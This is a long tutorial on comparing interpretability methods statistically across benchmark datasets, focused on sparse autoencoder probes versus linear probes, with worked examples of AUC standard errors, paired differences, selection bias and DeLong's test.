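# How to compare interpretability methods statistically across many benchmark datasets

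## The score table and the ideas needed to read it

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network represents internally. A large language model turns every piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have proposed many competing methods for reading concepts out of them. Papers therefore often end by reporting that method A scored higher than method B across dozens of datasets. Whether such a result supports a general claim about A and B is an awkward statistical question, because the datasets differ in size and difficulty and some closely resemble one another.

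### Probes, sparse autoencoders and AUC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether an email is spam. The language model does not change. Linear probes, which are very common, multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the products, and a high total counts as a yes. When a classifier this simple succeeds on new examples, the activations must carry the property in an easily readable form. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists space and time, sentiment, political ideology and truthfulness among the concepts that linear probes have found. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studies probes as monitors for AI systems that might conceal their objectives, because checking outputs alone could miss the problem.

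A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the SAE takes an activation vector x, computes a feature vector z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), which is at least as long as x, and reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. The W's and b's are learned weights and offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while penalising active features. One SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used on Google's Gemma-2-9b model has 16,384 features, of which about 408 are active at a time on average.

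To build an SAE probe, they keep the features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative training examples (1,024 of them in their experiments) and train a linear probe only on those. If features match concepts, this should help, particularly when labelled examples are scarce, but it may not, because an ordinary probe on the raw activations starts from the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, recommends comparing SAE probes with raw-activation probes, using matched information, whenever the target property is known in advance.

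A common score in such comparisons is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, four spam emails and five ordinary ones make 20 pairs, and a probe that scores the spam email higher in 17 of them has an AUC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC doesn't require a cut-off between yes and no, which helps when two probes produce scores on different scales.

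One dataset cannot settle which method is better in general, because it may happen to suit one of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 probing datasets, and raises this as a possible explanation for an earlier favourable report on SAE probes that used a single dataset. SAEBench, a widely used suite for evaluating SAEs, first ran its probing test on 5 datasets and later added a version based on the 113. Chanin audited the suite and found the larger version to be its most reliable metric, but that version also tunes its probes differently, so the number of datasets may not be the only reason.

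### Rows, columns and paired differences

Results of this kind go into a score table, with one row per task and one column per method. A task is one dataset with its labels and its split into training and test examples. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) has a small table comparing two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. The tuned version has a higher AUC than the plain version on the lymphography dataset (0.838 versus 0.775) but a slightly lower one on iris (0.931 versus 0.936).

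The paired difference is the score of method A minus the score of method B on the same task. With the tuned version as A, it is +0.063 for lymphography and −0.005 for iris. Subtracting within a row removes much of what makes one dataset harder than another: the scores in Demšar's table run from 0.583 to 1.000, the differences only from −0.008 to +0.063. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the algebra for two language models that answer the same questions, and it carries over to two methods on the same tasks:

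Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when both methods tend to do well on the same tasks. If the two columns have equal variance and correlate at 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the variance that a comparison of two unrelated sets of scores would have. Readers need the scores for each task to do this pairing, so they can't do it when a paper reports only the column averages.

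### Tests, intervals and posteriors

Suppose we test methods A and B on 100 unrelated tasks. A's AUC is 0.010 higher on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.040. The standard error of the mean estimates how much that average would typically vary if we drew another 100 tasks. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so here it is 0.040/√100 = 0.004.

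The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, usually that the true average difference is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. In the invented example, the mean is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, but it may also arise because the study protocol was violated, or because an analyst ran several analyses and reported the one with the smallest p-value. A p-value of 0.012 also doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.2% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true.

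A 95% confidence interval contains every value of the true difference that the same kind of test would not reject at the 0.05 level. With many tasks, it is roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.002 to 0.018. If researchers used this procedure repeatedly under valid assumptions, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. This does not imply a 95% probability that this particular interval contains it.

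A posterior distribution gives probabilities for the true difference. It combines the data with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each difference was beforehand. Under a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the invented data yield a 99.4% probability that A is better on average and an 89% probability that it is better by more than 0.005. A sceptical prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.004, lowers the 99.4% to 96%. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that researchers want to know how probable it is that A is better, and that a p-value does not give that probability. This is right, but computing a posterior requires someone to choose and defend a prior.

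Training in statistics does not reliably prevent the confusion. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found widespread misreadings in every group. One common error was treating a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

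### Three layers of variation

An error bar is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what varied to produce it. In a table of probe scores, at least three things can vary: the examples within a task, the training run, and the choice of tasks.

A task's training and test sets are both finite samples, so accuracy (the share of correct answers) varies with the examples drawn. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this variation by resampling the data in three classification problems and found that a simple binomial formula approximated it closely. By that formula, the measured accuracy of a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 and 1,000 test examples has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), or about 0.0095. A gap of 0.005 between two methods is small compared with that, although the gap varies less than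 either score when both methods are scored on the same examples.

Retraining on the same data can also change the score, because of randomness in the starting weights, the order of examples or the search for good settings. Bouthillier and colleagues reran five neural-network pipelines 200 times for each source of randomness within training. The starting weights generally contributed less than half as much variance as resampling the data. They hardly matter for a logistic-regression probe, but an SAE probe also depends on the random seed used to train its SAE. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each, and on several benchmark metrics a different variant scored best for each seed.

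These two layers together make up the within-task noise. The choice of tasks is a separate source of uncertainty, because a different researcher would have collected different datasets, and A might have done better or worse on them. The between-task spread is the standard deviation of the true paired differences across tasks, and adding test examples or seeds does not reduce it.

Published error bars often leave out this last layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their main probes with 10 random seeds that also reshuffled the data splits, which covers much of the within-task noise, but they used only one spam dataset and one honesty dataset. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two kinds of SAE on four text-classification tasks, with five pairs of SAEs per model, and obtains its 95% intervals by resampling test examples. A narrow interval of this kind is good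 evidence about those four tasks but very little evidence about any other. Some conferences now ask authors to state clearly which factors of variability their error bars capture, as in the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026).

A standard error over tasks, like the 0.004 in the invented example, mainly reflects the choice of tasks. Miller's model for questions, which treats them as random draws from a larger population, shows why when applied to tasks. Write the observed difference on task i as d_i = δ_i + e_i, where δ_i is the true difference and e_i is within-task noise. If the noise is independent from row to row and the n tasks are independent draws, then

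variance of the mean = (between-task variance + average within-task variance) / n

The standard error thus already includes within-task noise, along with the spread between tasks. If the between-task spread is 0.010 and the within-task noise has a standard deviation of 0.006, the standard error over 12 tasks is 0.0034. Measuring every row perfectly would lower it only to 0.0029, so adding tasks would help far more. Demšar's method reflects the same priority. He uses "sample size" to mean the number of datasets and assumes that each score in the table is already reliable.

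The standard error over tasks leaves out any error that all the rows share. If every score in column A depends on a single SAE, an unlucky training run can lower the whole column. This doesn't increase the spread across rows, so the standard error stays small. Detecting the problem requires training a second SAE. The standard error also cannot separate the layers for a single row, so it doesn't help decide whether a surprising difference on one task is real.

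### A constructed table of twelve tasks

The scores in the table below are invented. Method A might be an SAE probe and method B a probe on the raw activations. The 12 tasks fall into 6 task families. Tasks in the same family share examples, a source or a concept, so their results tend to be correlated. Differences are in thousandths of AUC, so +6 means +0.006.

| Task (constructed data) | Task family | A minus B, thousandths of AUC |
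|---|---|---|
| News 1 | News topics | +6 |
| News 2 | News topics | +8 |
| News 3 | News topics | +7 |
| Occupation 1 | Occupations | +4 |
| Occupation 2 | Occupations | +5 |
| Occupation 3 | Occupations | +3 |
| Emotion 1 | Emotions | +2 |
| Emotion 2 | Emotions | +1 |
| Grammar | Grammar | −30 |
| Entailment 1 | Entailment | −12 |
| Entailment 2 | Entailment | −10 |
| Code | Code | +9 |

(Entailment tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another.)

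Method A scores higher on 9 of the 12 tasks, a win rate of 75%. The median difference, halfway between the sixth and seventh values when sorted, is +0.0035, which also favours A. The mean difference is −0.0006, which favours the other method, because A's three losses total −0.052 and its nine wins total +0.045. The standard error over tasks is 0.0033, several times the size of the mean, so the mean alone doesn't show that either method is ahead.

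Most of the disagreement comes from the grammar task. The mean of the other eleven differences is +0.0021. Demšar distrusts averages over datasets because one total failure can outweigh fair results on most of the others, and he expects that people generally prefer a classifier that does well on as many problems as possible. But he allows that this behavior is sometimes desirable. The average suits an engineer who must install a single method for all 12 tasks and cares equally about every thousandth of AUC, and that engineer would do slightly better with B. Someone who will face just one of the 12 tasks, picked at random, has a three-in-four chance of doing better with A. The −30 might reflect a real weakness of A on grammar or an accident of one small test set, and the table doesn't show which.

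## Stating the claim and making the contest fair

In the constructed table, method A scores higher than method B on 9 of the 12 tasks, but B has a slightly higher mean. Whether "A beats B" is true therefore depends on whether "beats" refers to the number of tasks won or to the mean score, and a paper should specify which it means before reporting a test.

### Five meanings of "A beats B"

Each meaning has its own target quantity, the number the data are supposed to estimate. As before, δ_i is the true paired difference on task i and n is the number of tasks. S is a set of methods that someone already uses.

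| Claim | Target quantity | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A has the higher mean on these tasks | (δ_1 + … + δ_n)/n | Someone who will run exactly these tasks |
| A has the higher mean over a population of tasks | E[δ_T], for a task T drawn from the population | Someone choosing one default method for many future tasks |
| A wins on most tasks | Share of tasks with δ_i > 0 | Someone asking how widely an advantage holds |
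| A will probably win on the next task | P(δ_new > 0, given the data) | Someone with one new task and no means of testing both methods |
| A adds value to the toolkit S | E[AUC(S with A) − AUC(S)] | Someone who can train several methods and pick one for each task |

The mean on these 12 tasks and the mean over a population of tasks have the same estimate, −0.0006 in the constructed table, but different uncertainties. If the within-task noise has a standard deviation of 0.006, the standard error for these 12 tasks alone is 0.006/√12, or 0.0017, about half the 0.0033 for the population.

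A claim about a population of datasets also requires defining that population, and researchers rarely sample their datasets from a defined population. Kantamneni and colleagues originally collected their 113 datasets for other purposes, and they included some because they expected them to be hard for probes. The choice of datasets can greatly affect the results. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new SAE design outperforms the other SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers and both sparsity levels, but it is only marginally better on the 113 tasks. The two tests may also differ in how the probes are trained, but either way, a general claim about probing based on SAEBench alone would have been too strong.

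An estimate of the chance that A wins on the next task has to account for both A's share of wins and the uncertainty left by having only 12 tasks. If every share from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, and we ignore within-task noise, 9 wins out of 12 give a probability of (9 + 1)/(12 + 2), or 71%. This assumes that the next task resembles a random draw from the same source as the first 12, so it doesn't apply to someone with a new grammar task, who should expect worse from A.

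A method can lose on average and still add value to a toolkit. Suppose a user has only B for the 12 constructed tasks, and then A becomes available. If the user could always tell which method was better, they would switch to A on only the nine tasks it wins, and the mean AUC would rise by 0.045/12, or about 0.0038. If validation data wrongly led them to choose A on the grammar task as well, the gain would fall to about 0.0013. The value A adds therefore depends partly on how well the user can choose between the methods.

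### Weights

The means above give every task the weight 1/n. The general form is a weighted mean, w_1δ_1 + … + w_nδ_n, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, a skill's influence on the mean depends on how many tasks the compilers of the collection included for it. For example, 21 of the 113 tasks ask whether a particular phrase, such as "credit card", occurs in a text, so that one skill gets almost a fifth of the total weight.

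In the constructed table, weighting the six task families equally moves the mean from −0.0006 to −0.0033, because grammar's share of the weight rises from one in 12 to one in six. For someone who cares only about news and code, equally, the mean is +0.0080. Weighting by the number of test examples is a poor default because larger datasets are not necessarily more important. The right weights depend on the intended use. An author who chooses them after seeing the scores can often choose whether the result is positive or negative.

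### A contest over 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues asked the toolkit question. Their 113 binary tasks include telling front-page headlines from others, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and recognising basketball players by name. Each task has at least 100 test examples, and the average is 1,945. They ran most experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The probes use the activations at the last token (the last word or word fragment) of each text, except in a later experiment on pooling.

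On raw activations they trained five baseline methods:

- logistic regression, the standard linear probe;
- logistic regression on a smaller number of principal components, the directions in which activations vary most;
- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Each method had ten settings to choose from. The SAE side used only logistic regression, on 16 or 128 features from each of three SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. That makes roughly 50 baseline settings and 60 SAE settings per task, so both sides had similar amounts of tuning.

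The researchers expected SAE probes to lose when data were plentiful and balanced, because an SAE discards some of the information in the activations. They hoped for an advantage in four harder regimes because, if features match concepts, a probe limited to a few features has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

- Data scarcity: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% positive examples.
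- Label noise: random flips of up to half the training labels.
- Covariate shift: test texts that differ in kind from the training texts, for instance because they are in another language. Only 8 tasks cover this regime.

### The quiver of arrows

The main procedure, which Kantamneni and colleagues call the "quiver of arrows", simulates a practitioner who has several methods and picks one for each task. For a single task, it works as follows.

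1. Train all the baselines and compute each one's validation AUC, on examples held back from training.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new pick.
4. Subtract the test AUC in step 2 from the one in step 3.

The average of these differences over tasks estimates the added value of SAE probes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that logistic regression has the highest validation AUC among the baselines, 0.910, and an SAE probe reaches 0.915, so it replaces logistic regression as the pick. If the SAE probe's test AUC is 0.897 and that of logistic regression is 0.905, the difference for this task is −0.008. If the SAE probe had reached only 0.909 in validation, logistic regression would have remained the pick and the difference would have been zero.

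In standard conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues found that validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and that mean test AUC fell slightly. The other 99 tasks contributed no change, so on those 14 the SAE probes must have had a lower average test AUC than the baselines they replaced, despite doing better on the validation data.

Luck in selection may explain part of this. When several methods are close, the one that scores highest in validation usually owes some of its lead to chance, and six extra candidates make a lucky win more likely. The paper concedes that this could put SAE probes at a disadvantage. As a check, it also compares the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still do worse.

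Under data scarcity and class imbalance, validation picked SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but the mean did not improve meaningfully at any setting. The number of picks is weak evidence when data are very scarce, because most methods reach a perfect validation AUC with a handful of examples, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe. This rule increases the number of picks, but it could also make SAE probes look worse, because the toolkit's score drops whenever the SAE probe is worse than the baseline it replaces. Breaking ties towards the baseline would have left the score unchanged.

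### When validation data do not resemble test data

The procedure works only if the order of the methods on validation data predicts their order on test data. Label noise weakens that link. Suppose that the classes are balanced and that a fraction f of the validation labels are wrong at random. A method with a true AUC of a then has an expected validation AUC of

0.5 + (1 − 2f)(a − 0.5)

and the gap between any two methods shrinks by the factor 1 − 2f. With 40% wrong labels, a true gap of 0.020 becomes 0.004. An AUC this close to guessing, measured on about 200 validation examples, has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The gap between two methods varies less than that, because they share the examples, but it will often have the wrong sign. With 50% wrong labels the choice is a coin toss.

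Covariate shift can reverse the ranking. One SAE feature in the study identified English texts containing "living room" with a validation AUC of 1.0. On French translations, its AUC was only 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase, a failure that more English validation data would not have revealed.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore dropped the quiver for these two regimes and compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe. Logistic regression had the higher mean in both. This change is sensible, but the comparison now measures the mean difference between two particular methods instead of added value. For covariate shift, that mean covers only the 8 tasks.

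### How the baseline changes the win rate

A probe that reads only the last token misses anything the model represents earlier in the text and does not carry forward. Pooling combines information from all the tokens. A pooled SAE probe typically takes each feature's highest value across the tokens. This makes sense if each feature stands for one concept, because the maximum then shows whether the concept occurred.

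The earlier favourable report on SAE probes, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), pooled SAE features in this way and gave its baseline the same treatment, taking the maximum of each raw activation dimension. This looks even-handed, but Kantamneni and colleagues argue that it makes a weak baseline, because a single raw dimension is unlikely to have a meaning of its own. They built a stronger one, an attention-pooled probe, which computes

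score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = softmax_t(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe looks for there. The win rates depended heavily on which probes they compared:

| SAE side | Baseline side | SAE wins | Win rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 1 of 46 | 2.2% | 0.06% to 11.5% |
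| Max-pooled | Last token | 9 of 46 | 19.6% | 9.4% to 33.9% |
| Last token or pooled, picked by validation | Last token or attention-pooled, picked by validation | 4 of 46 | 8.7% | 2.4% to 20.8% |

The paper gives the percentages and describes the sample as 60 random datasets, but its appendix lists scores for only 46. The denominator cannot be 60, because no whole number of wins out of 60 comes to 2.2%. Wins of 1, 9 and 4 out of 46 reproduce all three percentages. The listed scores also fit. With the SAE that has about 408 active features, the last-token SAE probe is ahead on only one task, a set of true-or-false commonsense questions (0.708 versus 0.695). The max-pooled probe is ahead of the last-token baseline on 11 tasks, or on 9 if the margin must exceed 0.005, which suggests that the published count excludes very small leads.

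The intervals come from exact binomial probabilities and treat the tasks as independent draws. They are wide enough that 9 wins out of 46 are compatible with a long-run win rate of a tenth or a third. Tasks can also end in ties, so a win rate of 19.6% doesn't mean that the baseline won the other 80%. When scores are compared at three decimals, the max-pooled probe has 11 wins, 26 losses and 9 ties against the last-token baseline.

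Comparing a pooled SAE probe with a last-token baseline changes two things at once. Averaging the scores that Kantamneni and colleagues list for the 46 tasks separates them:

| Mean AUC over 46 tasks | Last token | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.934 | 0.940 (attention) |
| SAE features | 0.919 | 0.924 (maximum) |

Pooling raises the mean score by 0.005 or 0.006, both for raw activations and for SAE features. Switching from raw activations to SAE features lowers it by 0.015 or 0.016, with or without pooling. The two kinds of pooling differ, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that the jump from 2.2% to 19.6% came from reading the whole text and not from the SAE. Individual tasks show the same pattern, with the max-pooled SAE probe beating the last-token baseline but losing to the attention-pooled baseline. On a hate-speech task, the last-token baseline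 scores 0.722, the SAE probe 0.788 and the attention-pooled baseline 0.812. On recognising places in Manhattan, the same three methods score 0.780, 0.805 and 0.872.

These means also don't show that the last-token baseline already scores at least 0.990 on 21 of the 46 tasks. A new method could beat it by at most 0.010 on those tasks, but could fall short of it by much more.

### Choosing on test scores

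The quiver keeps test data out of the choice of method. If someone picks the method with the highest test AUC, adding a method can never lower the toolkit's score, because the maximum of a larger set is at least as high. If A and B are equally good on every task and noise gives their observed difference a standard deviation of 0.010, the better of the two test scores will exceed B's by 0.010/√(2π) on average, or 0.004. With six equally good added methods whose errors are independent, the spurious gain is almost 0.010. Using more tasks does not remove this bias, because it has the same direction on every task. It only narrows the error bar around the wrong number. Reporting the best of many random seeds has the same effect.

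The researchers had this problem in their own work. A few months before the paper, they published a post that recommended adding SAE probes to the toolkit, especially for scarce or mislabelled data. They later described reversing that recommendation in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the researchers took the highest test AUC. When they picked by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably find the better method, and they concluded that the earlier picks were probably right by chance. The first post also picked the best of its baselines by test AUC, a mistake that made the baselines, rather than the SAE probes, look stronger.

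Kantamneni and colleagues report a "slight leakage of test data". They used test AUC in standard conditions to decide which SAEs to use and how many features to give each probe. This probably matters little, because they made the choice once, from trends across all the tasks. The leakage also favours SAE probes, so it cannot explain a negative result.

The choice of layer may have worked against SAE probes. All the main experiments on Gemma used layer 20, where the baselines did best. In the discussion under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader objected that some concepts may be readable from a few features only at another layer. A baseline could make up for a badly chosen layer by combining many weakly related features, but a probe limited to a few features could not. A respondent agreed that this favours ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it makes a big difference.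 The reader suggested a good test, which is to include each method at several layers and use validation to choose among them.

### The case for SAE probes

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-relevant datasets. They pooled features over the whole text, converted each feature to a yes or no using a threshold, and kept all the SAE's features instead of selecting a few. Their baseline used a single token, so pooling may account for some of the advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the yes-or-no step and found it made their pooled SAE probes worse. The disagreement remains partly unexplained. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, both studies examined pooling, and attributing the whole difference to the baseline would require an experiment that matched the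 model, data, feature selection and classifier.

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system in production that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to a Japanese company's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the probes had to learn from synthetic messages and then work on real ones. SAE probes handled that shift better than ordinary probes or attention probes, even after extensive tuning of the attention probes. SAE probes also did better in Japanese, but not on English-only data.

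Goodfire suggests several possible reasons its result differs from earlier work, including a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller SAE, and the need to label individual tokens instead of whole texts. The SAE's training data may also matter. Goodfire trained its main SAE on both English and Japanese text, whereas the "living room" feature failed in French. Goodfire's result is a serious counterexample to any claim that SAE probes never help, but it covers a single task, would be one row in a score table, and comes from a company that sells interpretability. SAE probes also were not the best option on every measure. A smaller fine-tuned language model matched them when detections had to have exactly the right boundaries and beat them when partial overlap was enough.

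Kantamneni and colleagues found one apparent advantage of SAEs in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote far more often than logistic regression did. But the two matched it about equally often over the whole dataset, so the feature must have done worse on the rest. The feature may therefore be useful for finding label errors without being a better classifier. The researchers found that logistic regression could also expose such errors, but they thought SAEs made the work considerably easier because tools for inspecting and describing features already existed.

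They treat probing as a proxy for the usefulness of SAEs, and accept that even a perfect set of features might help probes only mildly. In an online exchange, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks similarly objects that SAEs could decompose activations perfectly into understandable features, and sparse probes might still not generalise much better than ordinary ones. If so, a poor win rate is evidence against using SAEs for probing, but only weak evidence about whether they find the right concepts.

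Synthetic data can test that second question more directly because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), logistic regression probes recover them with a mean F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.) Messy language datasets therefore do not fully explain the gap. However, the probes were trained on 2 million labelled activations, and SAE probes were supposed to help most when labels are scarce. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) adds that linear probes can beat SAEs and still be inadequate. When a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a label that is linear in the concepts can become nonlinear in the activations, and a linear probe may then fail on new combinations of concepts. In the paper's synthetic tests, computing the sparse features separately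 for each input recovers concepts that an SAE's single-pass encoder misses, so a win for probes over current SAEs need not extend to every sparse method.

A fairer comparison would vary one factor at a time. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing several SAEs, each with the same set of feature-selection rules, and giving ordinary probes the same tuning budget. The 113 tasks are now available as a Python package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, which runs baselines and SAE probes with similar commands and saves a separate results file for each dataset. It covers standard conditions, scarce data and class imbalance, but not label noise or covariate shift, so anyone testing Goodfire's explanation will have to build those tasks first.

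## Measuring the noise in each score

Suppose researchers tune two probes equally and make every choice without using the test data. On one task, probe A has an AUC of 0.905 and probe B has 0.897. A different test sample or random seed would have produced slightly different scores, so the gap of 0.008 is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much such scores usually vary.

### The standard error of an AUC

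AUC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative example. With 100 test examples, half of them positive, there are 2,500 pairs, but they carry far less information than 2,500 independent comparisons, because one oddly scored positive example affects 50 pairs at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that allows for this. With n₁ positive examples, n₀ negative examples and an AUC of A,

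SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positive examples both score above one random negative example. Q₂ is the chance that one random positive example scores above two random negative ones. If pairs that share an example were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would both equal A² and only the first term would remain.

Researchers can count Q₁ and Q₂ directly from the scores. Hanley and McNeil did this for one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, and obtained an AUC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. A common shortcut needs only the AUC, A: Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung disease, used this shortcut to check that 193 patients would give a precise enough estimate. The shortcut assumes a particular shape for the score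 distributions, but for the CT scans it gives a standard error of 0.033, close to the 0.032 from direct counting.

For an AUC of 0.90 on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the calculation is:

- Q₁ = 0.90/1.10 = 0.8182, so Q₁ − A² = 0.0082
- Q₂ = 1.62/1.90 = 0.8526, so Q₂ − A² = 0.0426
- SE² = (0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426)/2,500 = 0.00103
- SE = 0.032

The 113 probing tasks average 1,945 examples. With that many balanced examples, the standard error falls to 0.007 and the 95% interval is 0.886 to 0.914, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for 100 examples. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* calculates that an AUC of 0.9 needs 158 balanced cases for an interval 0.1 wide. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 takes 25 times as many cases, or about 3,900.

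Class imbalance makes scores noisier. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is 0.010 if the classes are balanced but 0.029 if only 5% of the examples are positive, which is close to the standard error for 100 balanced examples. Papers should therefore report the number of test examples in each class.

The formula can also give impossible intervals when the AUC is close to 1. For an AUC of 0.99 on 100 balanced examples, the usual interval runs from 0.97 to 1.01, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Computing the interval for log(A/(1 − A)), where A is the AUC, and converting back gives 0.930 to 0.999. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, which uses this transformation to combine studies, warns that the Hanley-McNeil approximation may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. Text datasets have the same problem when several examples come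 from one document or template.

### Why the difference is less noisy

Pairing reduces noise within a task for the same reason as it does across tasks: two probes tested on the same examples tend to gain or lose together. When the two AUCs have the same standard error SE and a correlation of r,

SE of the difference = SE × √(2(1 − r))

Here r is the correlation that would appear if someone drew many test sets for the same task. It is not the correlation between two columns of a score table, which also reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty. For two probes with AUCs near 0.90, the standard error of the difference is:

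| Correlation r | 100 test examples | 1,945 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

A single test set gives only one AUC per probe, so researchers must estimate r from the individual examples. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) estimates it with a conversion table that assumes normally distributed scores. DeLong's test, from *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, does not make that assumption and is now the standard choice.

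1. For each positive example, find the share of negative examples that score lower, once for each probe, and subtract B's share from A's.
2. For each negative example, find the share of positive examples that score higher, and subtract in the same way.
3. Divide the variance of the first set of differences by n₁ and the variance of the second by n₀. The sum is the variance of the AUC difference.
4. Divide the AUC difference by its standard error and look up the result in the normal distribution.

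Take the earlier example of four spam emails, five ordinary ones and a probe with an AUC of 0.85. Call it probe A, and suppose that under it the spam emails score above 5, 5, 4 and 3 of the ordinary ones. Under probe B the counts are 5, 4, 4 and 2, for an AUC of 0.75. Seen from the other side, the ordinary emails score below 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 of the spam emails under A, and below 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1 under B. The variance of the difference is 0.0133/4 + 0.0188/5 = 0.0071, and its square root is 0.084. The gap of 0.10 is thus 1.2 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.23. Treating the two AUCs as unrelated would have given a standard error of 0.23. (Nine emails are far too few for the normal distribution to be accurate, but the arithmetic is the same for larger sets.)

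For scores without such a formula, a paired bootstrap can estimate the error in the difference between methods. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses DeLong's test for AUC and the bootstrap for recall and F1. Each bootstrap round draws test examples at random with replacement, scores every method on that draw, and records the difference. Separate draws for each method would ignore the correlation between their scores and inflate the estimated error.

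Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation r of about 0.5. For two probes that read the same activations, r is probably higher than for two separate language models, but anyone with the individual predictions can compute it.

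In the constructed table, A trails B by 0.030 on the grammar task. If that task had 100 balanced test examples, AUCs near 0.90 and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the gap would be 2.1 standard errors. This would be weak evidence of a real difference because the gap is the most extreme of 12 results, and 12 independent tasks with no true differences would produce at least one gap of 2.1 standard errors or more over a third of the time. With 1,945 examples, the gap would be nine standard errors, and test sampling could not plausibly explain it. The differences on the emotion tasks, +0.002 and +0.001, are within the noise at either sample size.

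### Reruns and overlapping folds

DeLong's test treats the two trained probes as fixed and measures only the noise from sampling test examples. Rerunning an evaluation on one test set measures variation between runs but misses this sampling noise. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. If both always give the same answers, every rerun shows the same two-point gap, but a new set of 100 questions would move either score by about 5 points. Rerunning a logistic-regression probe with different random seeds also shows little variation, even though its score would change on a new test set.

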